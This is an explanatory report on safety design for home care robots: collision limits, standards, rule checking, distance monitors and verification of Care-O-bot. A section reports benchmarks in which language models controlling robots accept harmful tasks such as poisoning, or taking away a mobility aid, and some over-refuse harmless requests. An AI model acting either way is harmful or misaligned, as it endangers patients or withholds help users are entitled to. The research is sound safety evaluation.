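1X's home humanoid, NEO, is a good test of how far a designer can take these ideas, because it weighs the same as the invented robot. Its product page, *NEO*, lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg) and a height of 5 feet 6 inches. A soft polymer lattice wraps the hardware, and covers over the joints keep fingers out. Tendon drives move the limbs by using motors to pull on cords, so the limbs can be light. 1X also lists the drives as 95% backdrivable, which means someone who pushes against a limb can move it with little resistance from the gearing.

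These features lower the force of a collision. A light limb reduces m_R in the formula, the lattice works as padding, and a limb that yields is less likely to hold someone against a wall. NEO is unusually carefully designed for a robot of its size.

1X also claims a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250. Car-safety researchers developed the criterion in the early 1970s to estimate the risk of head injury from a record of the head's acceleration. To calculate it, an engineer takes a stretch of the impact lasting T seconds, finds the average acceleration a over that stretch in multiples of gravity (g), and works out

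HIC = T × a^2.5,

choosing the stretch that gives the highest result. The exponent makes a short, violent jolt count for much more than a long, gentle push. American crash rules for cars allow up to 700 over stretches of at most 15 milliseconds. A value of 250 over 15 milliseconds corresponds to an average of about 49 g.

The units are easy to get wrong. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger report in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that two early robotics papers entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. Because of the exponent of 2.5, that mistake makes the result about 300 times too large.

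NEO's figure is about a third of the car limit, but HIC is a poor measure of the injuries a home robot is likely to cause. In the last row of the table above, the invented robot bumps a woman's face at 0.5 m/s. The same spring model gives an HIC of only about 1, but the force is four times the contact limit for the face. A robot could also crush a finger or knock someone over without shaking their head. 1X does not specify which part of NEO hits the head, how fast it is moving, or whether the figure covers a fall.

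NEO's hands can move at 8 m/s. If a hand and forearm have an effective mass of 1 kg, they would carry 32 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. Without padding, the same hand would have to move slower than about 0.26 m/s to stay within the contact limit for a face, and NEO walking at 1.4 m/s would hit an adult's chest with about 917 N. The padding will reduce these forces considerably, but 1X does not publish its stiffness or thickness, so outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

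1X states that NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), more than twice its own weight. That takes about 690 N of force, nearly five times the limit for sustained pressure on the chest. An outstretched arm is weaker, with a payload of 18 pounds (8 kg), but a machine that can lift 70 kg is still too strong for the designers' argument to apply. It will be gentle with a person only while its software or a remote operator keeps it gentle.

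People want a home robot to carry laundry and move furniture, and some will hope it can help them off the floor. But each extra kilogram of lifting capacity makes the robot's safety depend more on its software and less on the physical limits of its body.

### Rules for legged robots

In October 2026 China published its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for matters such as perception and decision-making, and the sixth covers simulated testing, according to *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), a report by 央视网, the website of the state broadcaster CCTV.

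One figure in them, a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s for a humanoid close to people, matches the invented robot exactly. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article in the newspaper Beijing Daily, gives this figure, which is about half an adult's strolling pace. The newspaper calls the speed a red line for safety but also describes it as advisory.

A speed limit is easy to check, but it limits force only if the robot's weight is known. The 30 kg robot already exceeds the chest limit at 0.5 m/s. A 60 kg humanoid at the same speed would reach about 387 N, and walking slowly would not reduce the energy of its fall. Most of the other figures that Beijing Daily reports are about competence. For example, a humanoid must be able to walk steadily at 1 m/s or more on level ground and pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre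 that led the drafting of the motion control part, described the figures as minimums.

The first international standard for legged robots, ISO 18646-5, also measures competence. 吴 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reported that the standard, whose development Chinese experts led, was published around the start of September. Laboratories will use it to compare how well robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. In describing the standard's scope, ISO (2026) rules out using it to verify or validate safety requirements. The results will still interest anyone judging safety, because a robot that copes with stairs should fall less often.

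ISO is developing a standard that does cover the safety of self-balancing robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. It will apply to robots in industrial settings, so the maker of a legged robot for a flat like the woman's would still have to adapt its requirements.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics, an American company that makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Its approach to falls is unusual. When its sensors detect someone, the robot moves out of the way, stops or sinks to its knees, depending on the situation (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026).

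Kneeling makes mechanical sense, though the headline's "fear" is a joke. A robot has less potential energy when its centre of mass is lower, although halving that height would still leave a 30 kg robot with about 130 joules. The larger benefit is probably that a robot resting on its knees and feet doesn't need to keep balancing, so it can lose power without toppling.

Kneeling works only if the robot detects the person in time, though. That makes it a protective device, which ISO 12100 ranks one step below a body that is safe whatever the software does. Kneeling also suits a warehouse better than a home. A worker can walk past a kneeling robot, which then stands up again, but a robot that kneels whenever someone comes near can't hand anyone a glass of water.

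### Frail bodies and hot tea

The contact limits come from tests on people quite unlike the woman of 82. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, says that such limits should keep the strain on a worker from going beyond the onset of pain or the onset of injury, depending on the risk. Injury here means a swelling or a small bruise.

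Zanella and colleagues consider pain a cautious threshold, since healthy people feel pain before they suffer even a mild injury. That may not be true of an old woman with thin skin and brittle bones. If she takes a blood thinner, as in the medicine example, even a small bruise can spread. Nobody can reliably correct the formula for her, because there is no established factor for converting a healthy adult's limit into a frail adult's. A cautious maker could halve the limits, which would also halve the permitted speeds, and admit that the size of the reduction is a judgement.

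The scope of ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes service robots, consumer products, healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments (ISO, 2025), so these limits aren't intended for her. It also excludes the hazards of putting an arm on a mobile base. Applying these factory limits to a robot in a flat is better than having none, but the maker can't present the result as compliance.

The existing limits have gaps even for healthy adults. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) reports that energy-based limits don't yet cover shearing, where a surface strikes at an angle and drags across the skin. It gives first estimates for hands and fingers, based on experiments on pig tissue. Shearing matters for older people because their skin tears easily, and a robot arm reaching past someone to put down a cup is more likely to scrape them than to hit them squarely.

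The object a robot holds can matter more to safety than the robot itself. Roberta Nelson Shea, who works on technical compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, asked a conference to imagine a "wimpy" robot handling a knife. "Is this an acceptable collaborative application?" she asked, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. A blade concentrates force on a tiny area, so a robot within its force limit can still far exceed the pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO dropped the idea of a collaborative robot in 2025 because only a whole application, including the tool and the task, can count as collaborative.

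For the woman, the more likely danger is a cup of tea carried by the robot. A bump too gentle to leave a mark on her could still tip the tea into her lap, and the collision formula doesn't account for temperature. The limits on the robot's body don't address this risk, so its maker has to supply a lidded cup or keep the robot from carrying hot drinks.

The last difficulty is that a robot slow enough to be safe in every case would be too slow to be useful. If the maker assumes that any collision might trap the woman's face, the formula permits about 0.04 m/s. Carrying a glass of water back from a kitchen 10 metres away would then take about four minutes, compared with 20 seconds at 0.5 m/s. She would probably get up and fetch it herself, which would expose her to the risk of a fall instead of a bump. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot kept switched off would trivially satisfy the standards.

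They calculated the same trade-off for a Franka Emika Panda, a light industrial arm. If the arm could detect that a collision would involve a less sensitive body part that was free to move, it could go more than ten times as fast as when it had to allow for trapping someone's face. They recommend sensors that track people and continuously adjust the speed limit. With such sensors, the woman's robot could travel at 0.5 m/s in an empty hallway and move very slowly over the last metre to her chair.

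Most makers will want a robot that moves faster when nobody is near and slows down around people, and for a useful robot they are probably right. But the robot then slows down only if its sensors detect the person. A sensible compromise is to have the hardware cap the speed at a level where a collision would bruise someone, and use the sensors to keep the robot below the speed at which a collision would hurt.

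## Limiting which actions the robot may take

A light robot that slows down near people can still hand someone the wrong pills, so its designers have to limit what it does as well as how hard it can hit them. They can give it a short list of actions, write rules about when it may use each one, or let a language model make the plans and rely on the model to refuse bad requests. Fewer restrictions make the robot more useful but leave more behaviour that its designers can't check before they sell it.

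### Fixed menus

The woman's robot might have only six actions: speak a stored reminder, fetch an object from a list, follow her, call her daughter, return to its charger and stop. If the controller has no command for opening the pill box, nothing anyone says can make the robot open it. Six actions are also easy to examine with a guide-word analysis.

A robot's list of permitted actions can be longer than it looks. A robot allowed to bring any of twenty objects to any of five places has a hundred possible actions, and one of them may put drain cleaner next to the user's water glass.

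A useful action can also do harm at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) simulated a hospital robot with just 11 skills, such as going to a place and picking up an object. They had a language model write 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, using only those skills and the objects in the room. One instruction is to give a patient the medicine labelled for someone else. A care robot may well need to hand over medicine, so its designers can't always remove that skill and must instead specify when the robot may use it.

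### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules limit a robot's actions in a form that people outside engineering can read. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five stages. A team lists what the robot can sense and do, writes the rules with users, lawyers and ethicists, checks the rules against each other, builds them into the robot and verifies the result. If any stage fails permanently, the team should cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a positive outcome.

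Their running example is ALMI, a project in which a mobile robot with an arm helps someone with mild impairments to cook pasta and calls for help after a fall. One of ALMI's rules has the robot announce a mealtime within ten minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds her later. A rule for the medicine reminder could follow the same pattern:

```
when MedicineDue then RemindUser within 10 minutes
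    unless userAsleep then RemindLater
    unless missedYesterday then CallDaughter
```

The first line names a trigger, a response and a deadline. Each "unless" line is an exception with its own response. If more than one exception applies, the robot follows the last one. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the same order when applying such rules to a running system. So if the woman is asleep and missed yesterday's tablet, the robot calls her daughter. If the two exceptions were in the opposite order, the robot would let her sleep and not call her daughter.

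An exception can also undo an earlier one. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot opens the curtains on request. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway. This rule is humane and easy to state, but the robot can follow it only if it can recognise undress and distress. That probably requires a camera in the bedroom, which creates a privacy problem that the rule was partly meant to avoid.

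Rules that are sensible one at a time can contradict each other. Suppose the woman doesn't want visitors to hear about her medicine, and the designer adds this:

```
when VisitorArrives then not RemindUser within 60 minutes
```

A woman's neighbour arrives at 8:55, and her medicine is due at 9:00. The medicine rule requires a reminder by 9:10, but the visitor rule forbids one until 9:55, so the robot cannot obey both. A silent message on its screen might satisfy everyone if she looks at it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether her privacy matters more than taking her medicine on time.

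Software can find such conflicts before the robot encounters them. Calinescu and colleagues translate the rules into a mathematical language for timed events and use a program to check each pair of rules for conflicts. In ALMI's rules, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if she doesn't agree to the call, it must not call for four minutes. If she refuses help after a fall and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot has to call within two minutes, while the ban is still in force. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because the robot then always has at least a minute left to report the smoke.

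A pairwise check misses faults that come from the robot's purpose. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets lawyers, ethicists and other non-programmers write and debug rules. The tool draws on components that researchers had already tried in nine case studies. Calinescu and colleagues report that this approach finds a fault in the fall rule, which bans the robot from calling for help without the user's agreement. An unconscious user can't agree, so the robot would never call for help when she needed it most. Calinescu's team repairs the rule by applying the ban only if she is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to ask whether she is all right and detect whether she answers.

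Even the repaired rule is easy to implement incorrectly. Calinescu and colleagues write that, when ALMI applies it, the robot blocks the call unless the user agrees or a more urgent trigger applies. An engineer who programmed that sentence literally would reintroduce the original fault. The sentence is probably just loosely worded, but it shows why they also check the finished design against the rules. In their example, a robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall, so it calls for help after five minutes instead of four. The checker prints the sequence of events that led to the delay.

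These checks show that the rules are consistent and that a model of the robot obeys them, but they can't show that the rules are the right ones. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which turns such rules into logic that standard solvers can run, still calls for a "comprehensive ethical review of the entire system".

### A monitor that keeps its distance

Rules like these depend on the main controller carrying them out. A safety monitor is a separate, simpler program or circuit that can slow, stop or override the main controller, so it works even when the main controller doesn't follow the rules. A monitor that keeps the robot away from people can be very simple.

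Let d be the distance between the robot and the woman, and d_min the closest the robot may come. The difference h = d − d_min is a barrier function: it is positive while the robot is far enough away and zero at the boundary. The monitor doesn't let h shrink faster than a fixed multiple of itself:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the woman is standing still, h shrinks at exactly the robot's approach speed v, so the condition becomes

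v ≤ α(d − d_min).

The permitted speed falls to zero as the robot nears the boundary. Even if a faulty controller constantly commands full speed, h can't fall below its starting value times e^(−αt), which shrinks over time but never reaches zero. The robot therefore never crosses the boundary, and the proof holds whatever the controller commands.

With α = 1 per second and d_min = 0.3 m, the robot may approach at its usual 0.5 m/s until it is 0.8 m away and must then slow down. The last column shows what happens if the sensor reads 0.2 m too far:

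| True distance | Permitted speed, accurate sensor | Permitted speed, sensor reads 0.2 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0 | 0 |

With the bad reading, the robot crosses the 0.3 m line at 0.2 m/s and comes within 0.1 m of her. The guarantee has failed, but the robot doesn't touch her because the error is smaller than the 0.3 m margin. With an error of 0.4 m, it would touch her at 0.1 m/s, which is about the contact limit for the face.

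The remedy is to add the largest expected error to the margin. If the monitor uses 0.5 m instead of 0.3 m, the robot stays at least 0.3 m away even when the sensor reads 0.2 m too far. But when the sensor is right, the robot stops half a metre away, and the woman has to lean forward for her glass of water unless the arm can reach across the gap. The larger margin works only if the error has a limit. If the camera misidentifies her as a heap of blankets, the monitor has no distance to check.

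This calculation assumes that the person stands still. If she walks towards the robot at speed u, the gap closes at v + u, so the robot's speed v must stay below α(d − d_min) − u. If she approaches at 0.5 m/s, the robot must be stationary by the time they are 0.8 m apart and then back away. If there is a wall behind the robot, or if she trips and falls towards it, limiting its speed will not keep them apart.

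The designer also has to choose α. With α = 5 per second, the robot could stay at full speed until it was 0.4 m away, which saves time, but it would then have to brake at up to 2.5 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s². That leaves less margin for software delays and could spill a full glass of water.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a general trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how strictly it enforces its limits. The distance monitor is about as strict as software gets, but it covers only one number, so it wouldn't stop the robot from bringing her the drain cleaner as long as the robot moved at a safe speed.

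### Proving things about the Care-O-bot

Designers can seek a similar guarantee about which actions a robot chooses by checking every sequence of events in a model of the robot. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) did this in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* for the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray. It worked in a three-bedroom house near Hatfield, England, that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. The robot chose its actions with 31 if-then rules. One rule lowers the tray if it is raised and empty, and changes the colour of a light so that people know the robot is moving.

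Webster and colleagues modelled the rules, the house and one occupant. The model ran from noon to 9 p.m., and each hour the occupant did one of six things, such as watching television, sending the robot to the kitchen or doing nothing. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model and looks for one that violates a stated requirement. They gave it four:

- If the occupant sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
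- If the occupant sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot hasn't yet offered to watch too, it eventually comes over and asks.
- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

The checker found no violation in any run. On a laptop, each requirement took less than 20 seconds.

Six choices leave out most of what people do at home, so the team recorded a real occupant for about four and a half days and added the activities to the model. In the largest version, the occupant could be doing any of 133 combinations of activities, such as sitting in the dining area while eating and taking medicine. That model had more than four million states for each requirement and took about 14 minutes to check, and all four requirements still held.

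This is much stronger than a demonstration in which the robot happens to behave well, but the requirements are weaker than they sound. The medicine requirement covers only an internal variable, so the robot could meet it by registering that the tablet is due and never mentioning it. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so registering the 5 p.m. tablet at 8:30 would still meet the requirement. For the woman's blood thinner, a maker would want to prove that the robot speaks within ten minutes, as the SLEEC version of the rule requires.

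The model also assumed perfect sensors, so the proof didn't account for faults such as a broken pressure pad in the sofa. The model included only one person in the house, and it covered the robot's high-level decisions but not its steering or grip.

Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, show how much depends on such choices. They modelled the same 31 behaviours, but included two features that the first study of the robot had left out: each behaviour has a priority, and a more important behaviour can interrupt some less important ones. They also let the doorbell, the fridge door and the television change at any moment. They could no longer prove any of the properties from the first study. For example, the robot might never reach the kitchen because a higher-priority behaviour kept it from starting or interrupted it on the way.

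Some of these failures may be far-fetched, such as a doorbell that never stops ringing, and Dixon and colleagues don't give the sequences of events that lead to them. But their list of priorities contains an ordinary problem. The medicine reminder has a priority of 50 and other behaviours can interrupt it, while the warning about an open fridge door has a priority of 60 and nothing can interrupt it. A woman who leaves the fridge open while she makes supper could therefore get the fridge warning instead of the reminder to take her medicine. No designer would choose that order on purpose, and one who noticed it could quickly correct it.

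### Behaviours that users write

The proofs apply to the rules the maker shipped. People at home will want to change those rules, and researchers at the Hertfordshire house also worked on a template-based system for teaching the robot new behaviours. There are good reasons to allow this, since the woman knows better than any engineer when she wants company and which chair she likes.

But suppose she adds a rule that the robot should keep quiet while the television is on. She is thinking of its offers to join her, but the robot can't know that. Although her rule and the maker's are both reasonable, the robot now doesn't remind her about her tablet if a programme she likes is on at 5 p.m.

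With 31 behaviours there are 465 pairs that could interfere with each other, and each new behaviour adds at least 31 more. The Care-O-bot's way of breaking ties makes this worse, because the software loads behaviours of equal priority in a random order and the robot runs whichever comes first. A user-written behaviour could therefore work all week and then fail to run after a restart because another one loaded before it.

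The obvious answer is to run the model checker again after every change. Engineers built the early models of the Care-O-bot by hand, which would be impractical for a customer, but Gainer, Dixon and colleagues automated the verification of its behaviours in *CRutoN*. The checks take from ten seconds to a quarter of an hour, so they could easily run while the robot charges. It is harder to decide what the robot should do when a check fails. A model checker reports a failure as a long list of states, which a frail woman of 82 can't use. She needs a plain question, such as whether the robot may interrupt the television for her medicine.

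A maker could avoid much of the trouble by preventing users' instructions from overriding or silencing the medicine reminder, the call for help or the stop command. Users could still add and reorder anything to do with company, lights or tidying. A user would lose a little control over her own robot, and she may have good reason to want the reminder quiet, perhaps because her doctor has stopped the tablet, so her daughter or the pharmacist needs a way to switch it off.

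### When a language model makes the plan

Most people would rather ask a robot for something to eat and have it work out the rest than write rules for it. Language models make that possible, but the designer no longer knows in advance which requests the robot will get or which sequence of actions it will choose. Safety then depends partly on whether the model refuses harmful requests.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots from December 2023. They described a robot with arms and a camera and asked each chatbot to rate a list of tasks, including 31 harmful ones such as theft, blackmail and poisoning. In one version of the prompt, the chatbot rated only how feasible each task was, and in the other it also rated whether the task was acceptable.

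| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four chatbots accepted the harmful task of taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. This could seriously harm a woman who needs a walking frame to reach the toilet. The chatbots also did better when the name of the task made the harm obvious. They were more likely to reject "physical theft" than an instruction to collect people's credit cards.

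Azeem and colleagues call a model unsafe if it fails even once, just as engineers would ground a new aircraft if one critical part failed in a small test. That standard makes sense for a machine that can act on any request, but some of the failures are debatable. A chatbot that calls poisoning feasible is factually correct and might still refuse to do it. The chatbots also only filled in a table, once for each version of the prompt, and did not control a robot. Just asking about acceptability cut the share of wrong ratings from about a fifth to about an eighth.

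Azeem and colleagues separately tested two models, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B, for discrimination. When a robot needed someone to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 nearly always favored a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. Mistral chose sadness when asked which expression a robot should show on seeing an "elderly" person. A short list of permitted actions wouldn't prevent this, since smiling and looking sad are both harmless in themselves.

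All four chatbots were out of date by the time a journal published the study in 2025. Nakao and Takemoto's study of the simulated hospital robot, which tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026, is a much better guide to recent ones. Each model received a description of the robot's 11 skills and of a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, followed by one harmful instruction. It had to reply with a command for the robot or refuse. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

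On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 6.3% for the best model, or 17 of the 270 instructions, to 98.1% for the worst. An old version of GPT-3.5 violated them in 93.3% of cases. The averages for model families were 13.5% for Claude, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT and 80.7% for Llama. Newer models did better, and so did larger ones among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If newer models have kept improving, those released since April will refuse more of these instructions.

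The median violation rate was 23.7% for the company-run models and 72.8% for the open-weight ones. Nakao and Takemoto point out that privacy rules often push hospitals towards models they can run themselves. The maker of the woman's robot might make the same choice so that her conversations stay in the flat and the robot works when the internet is down. A model small enough to run on a 30 kg robot is also likely to be one of the less safe ones. Extra medical training didn't reliably help, as only seven of the 14 medically trained models had a lower violation rate than the general model they came from.

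Overall rates also don't show which instructions the models fail to refuse. The models were fairly good at refusing theft and vandalism, which an old woman living alone is unlikely to ask for anyway. They were worse at refusing to delay an emergency response or change the settings of a medical device, because such requests look like ordinary work. She might make a similar request after a fall, telling the robot that it's nothing and it shouldn't bother anyone. It isn't clear that the robot should overrule her. With the SLEEC rule for falls, somebody at least has to decide that in advance, whereas a language model's response may differ each time, depending on how she phrases the request.

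A robot that refused everything wouldn't help its user either. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and found that the models refused 11.9% of these on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, and within the Claude and Gemini families, the versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless requests. People will soon stop using a robot that refuses to fetch a pill box one time in three.

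These tests probably overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. Nakao and Takemoto switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and some models might refuse more often with it on. They also relied on a single automatic judge, although they checked 45 of its verdicts by hand and broadly agreed with them. The tests may understate the risk because they used only plain instructions, and people can also deliberately manipulate language models into ordering harmful physical actions. Nakao and Takemoto conclude that even the best models they tested aren't safe enough to control a robot on their own among patients. That is hard to dispute for a model that fails on 17 of 270 plain requests.

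### Let the model propose and something else decide

The easiest fix is to instruct the model to behave responsibly. When Nakao and Takemoto added such a reminder to the prompts of the 17 worst models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3% of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Ramnauth and colleagues explain that a prompt can make a behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, so designers shouldn't expect much more from this method.

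Some researchers recommend an approach from robotics, where engineers have long put a separate layer between a learned controller and the motors. In their system, one model proposes an action and an observer checks it against a list of constraints. The observer can block the action, request another or redirect the interaction. The researchers have used the system for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the observer may misjudge the situation and social norms are hard to turn into tests.

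This arrangement suits physical actions better than conversation, because designers can list the robot's possible actions but not everything it might say. In the woman's robot, the language model could interpret what she says and propose an action from the list. The SLEEC rules would determine whether the robot may carry it out then, and the distance monitor would control how fast it approaches her. Suppose she asks for her pill box again because she forgot yesterday's tablet, and the model proposes fetching it. A rule forbids this once she has taken the day's dose, regardless of how persuasive she was or how the model reasoned, so the robot calls her daughter instead.

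The rule still depends on the robot correctly identifying what it is fetching. If she keeps spare tablets in the sugar bowl, the model proposes to fetch the sugar bowl and the rule allows it. The robot's record will also be wrong if she took the day's tablet while it was in another room. A designer could make the robot ask before fetching anything that might hold medicine, but being questioned whenever she wanted sugar would irritate her a good deal.

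Checking one action at a time also misses harm that builds up over many actions. Ramnauth and colleagues worry about conversations in which every reply is acceptable but the conversation as a whole goes wrong. Fetching can be harmful in the same way. It is kind to bring a user a glass of water, but if the robot brings her everything for a year, she may hardly walk any more, and her legs will be weaker the next time she has to get up by herself. To prevent that, the robot would have to keep track of how often it fetches things for her and sometimes suggest that they go to the kitchen together.

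## Limiting the robot's personality and speech

The woman's robot can suggest that they walk to the kitchen together, but this helps only if she listens. That depends partly on how the robot looks, moves and talks, so designers limit those as well. They want her to like the robot enough to take its reminders seriously, but not so much that she stops ringing her daughter.

### The designer's choices

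The settings below are one cautious combination. No standard prescribes them.

| Choice | Setting for the woman's robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Plainly a machine, with no human face | A human face leads people to expect human understanding |
| Character | The same name, voice and manner every day | She learns what to expect and notices when something is wrong |
| Manner | Deferential about her habits, firm about fire and medicine | It is her home, but some warnings can't wait |
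| Openness | Tells her it is a machine, without waiting for her to ask | She may forget, or be too embarrassed to ask |
| Feelings | Never tells her that it loves, misses or needs her | She might feel guilty about switching it off |
| Forbidden topics | No advice on doses, symptoms, investments or her will | A confident wrong answer could do serious harm |
| Session limits | Winds up a long chat and suggests ringing someone | Talking to the robot could crowd out human company |
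| Handover | Calls a named person if she mentions chest pain or suicide | The robot can neither examine her nor comfort her properly |

Some of these limits are hard to apply. To avoid giving advice on symptoms, the robot has to recognise that "a funny tightness" is a symptom, and a handover to a person works only if somebody picks up the phone. A session limit can also be unkind to a user who can't sleep and has nobody to ring at three in the morning, because ending the conversation after half an hour leaves her alone.

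### A seal and a lamp

The makers of PARO and ElliQ set these limits differently. PARO is a furry robotic baby seal from Japan that weighs about as much as a newborn baby and never speaks. According to *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 review of socially assistive devices, it senses touch and sound, moves its head, flippers and tail, and can learn to respond to a name. A simple model of emotions lets it act happy, angry or sleepy.

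Takanori Shibata, PARO's inventor, modeled the robot on a seal, an animal few people have handled, after people compared his earlier robot cat with real cats and found it disappointing. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* (2014), which he wrote with two co-authors, presents PARO as a medical device for treatment without drugs. It lists benefits such as less stress and anxiety, but acknowledges that evidence for the robot's effects was still lacking.

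ElliQ's maker gave the robot a body that doesn't resemble any living thing, but lets it talk a great deal. The maker therefore limits the robot's behaviour, for example by capping how many times a day it can approach the user.

PARO can't talk, so it can't state the wrong dose or tell anyone that it loves them, and it needs no list of forbidden topics. But its whole body acts out feelings it doesn't have, and a person with dementia may mistake it for a live animal. ElliQ's user can see that it is a machine, but it can say something false or upsetting. The woman's robot has to speak to do its job, so it has the same risks as ElliQ, and giving it fur and big eyes would add PARO's.

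### A robot dog that crouches

Posture affects how safe people feel around a robot even when its speed stays the same. *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) compared a dominant and a submissive manner in Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. Spot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised in the dominant manner, and crawled on bent legs with its arm drawn in for the submissive one. Its top speed was 0.5 m/s in both.

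Twenty-one volunteers, with an average age of 28, each walked past the robot 32 times. In half the trials they met it head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and in the other half their paths crossed. On average, they rated the submissive robot's safety at 3.5 out of 5 and the dominant one's at 3.2. The difference is statistically clear but small, about the same as the difference between crossing the robot's path and meeting it head-on.

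Posture changed what people felt, but trackers on the volunteers and the robot showed no significant difference in how close they came to each other, how quickly they got past, or who went first at the crossing.

About half of the volunteers described the dominant robot more negatively, with words such as "scary" and "rude". Some disliked how it seemed to look at them, although they had mistaken the gripper on its arm for a face. But one volunteer preferred the dominant robot because the crouching one looked like a stalking dog about to pounce, and an old woman who had once been bitten by a dog might well feel the same way.

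The sample was young, mostly male and highly educated, and everyone had at least seen pictures or videos of Spot. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore warn against generalising to people who know little about such machines. The woman's robot also has wheels, so it can't crouch. Its maker could still have it fold its arm away before passing her and avoid sudden changes of posture, which some volunteers found threatening. Both measures are cheap, but neither softens a collision, and a heavy robot with a meek manner could seem safer than it is.

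### Why people ignore an annoying robot

A deferential robot still has to interrupt sometimes, and users are more likely to heed it if it has social credibility, meaning that they take it seriously as a social partner. Menon and Holthaus (2019), in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, argue that a robot gains social credibility by following the social norms of its surroundings and loses it by breaking them. Following someone into the bathroom, for example, would break a norm.

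Credibility matters for safety because an assistive robot often can't remove a danger itself. If the oven has been left on, the robot can warn its user, but she has to turn it off herself. If she has stopped listening to the robot, the warning won't protect her.

Menon and Holthaus collect evidence from several fields on how this happens. Users in one study found a robot's reminders irritating when they came too often, in a mechanical voice or at a bad moment. Drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed-warning system, even though they agreed it was useful. Airline pilots sometimes responded to an unexpected alert by trying to debug the automation. In the same way, the woman might hear an unfamiliar alarm, decide that the robot has gone wrong and look for its off switch while the pan burns.

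Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian (2019), in *How a Robot’s Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, tested part of this argument with 30 people at the University of Hertfordshire's robot house. Each person solved Sudoku puzzles while a wheeled robot with an arm searched the house for hazards. The robot interrupted them four times: once about the oven, twice about power sockets and once about a second robot that was supposedly overheating. Each time, the person could act or carry on with the puzzle.

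For 15 people, the robot kept a suitable distance, approached from the front and began with "Excuse me?" For the other 15, it passed too close, came up from behind and began with "Hey!" The warnings had the same wording for both groups.

People tended to respond more often to the polite robot than to the rude one, especially at the second warning about the sockets. Those with the rude robot sometimes got up to look but left the appliance on, and they took longer on average to switch off the sockets. Both groups responded less to the second socket warning than to the first, so people tired of repetition even when the robot was polite.

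None of these differences was statistically significant, and Holthaus and colleagues hadn't expected significance from such a small preliminary study. They also changed five things about the robot at once, so nobody can tell whether the greeting mattered more than the approach from behind. The polite robot's average warmth score was 2.70, lower than the rude one's 2.79, although their summary says the polite robot did better on every item. The experiment gives a reason to run a larger trial but is weak evidence for the theory.

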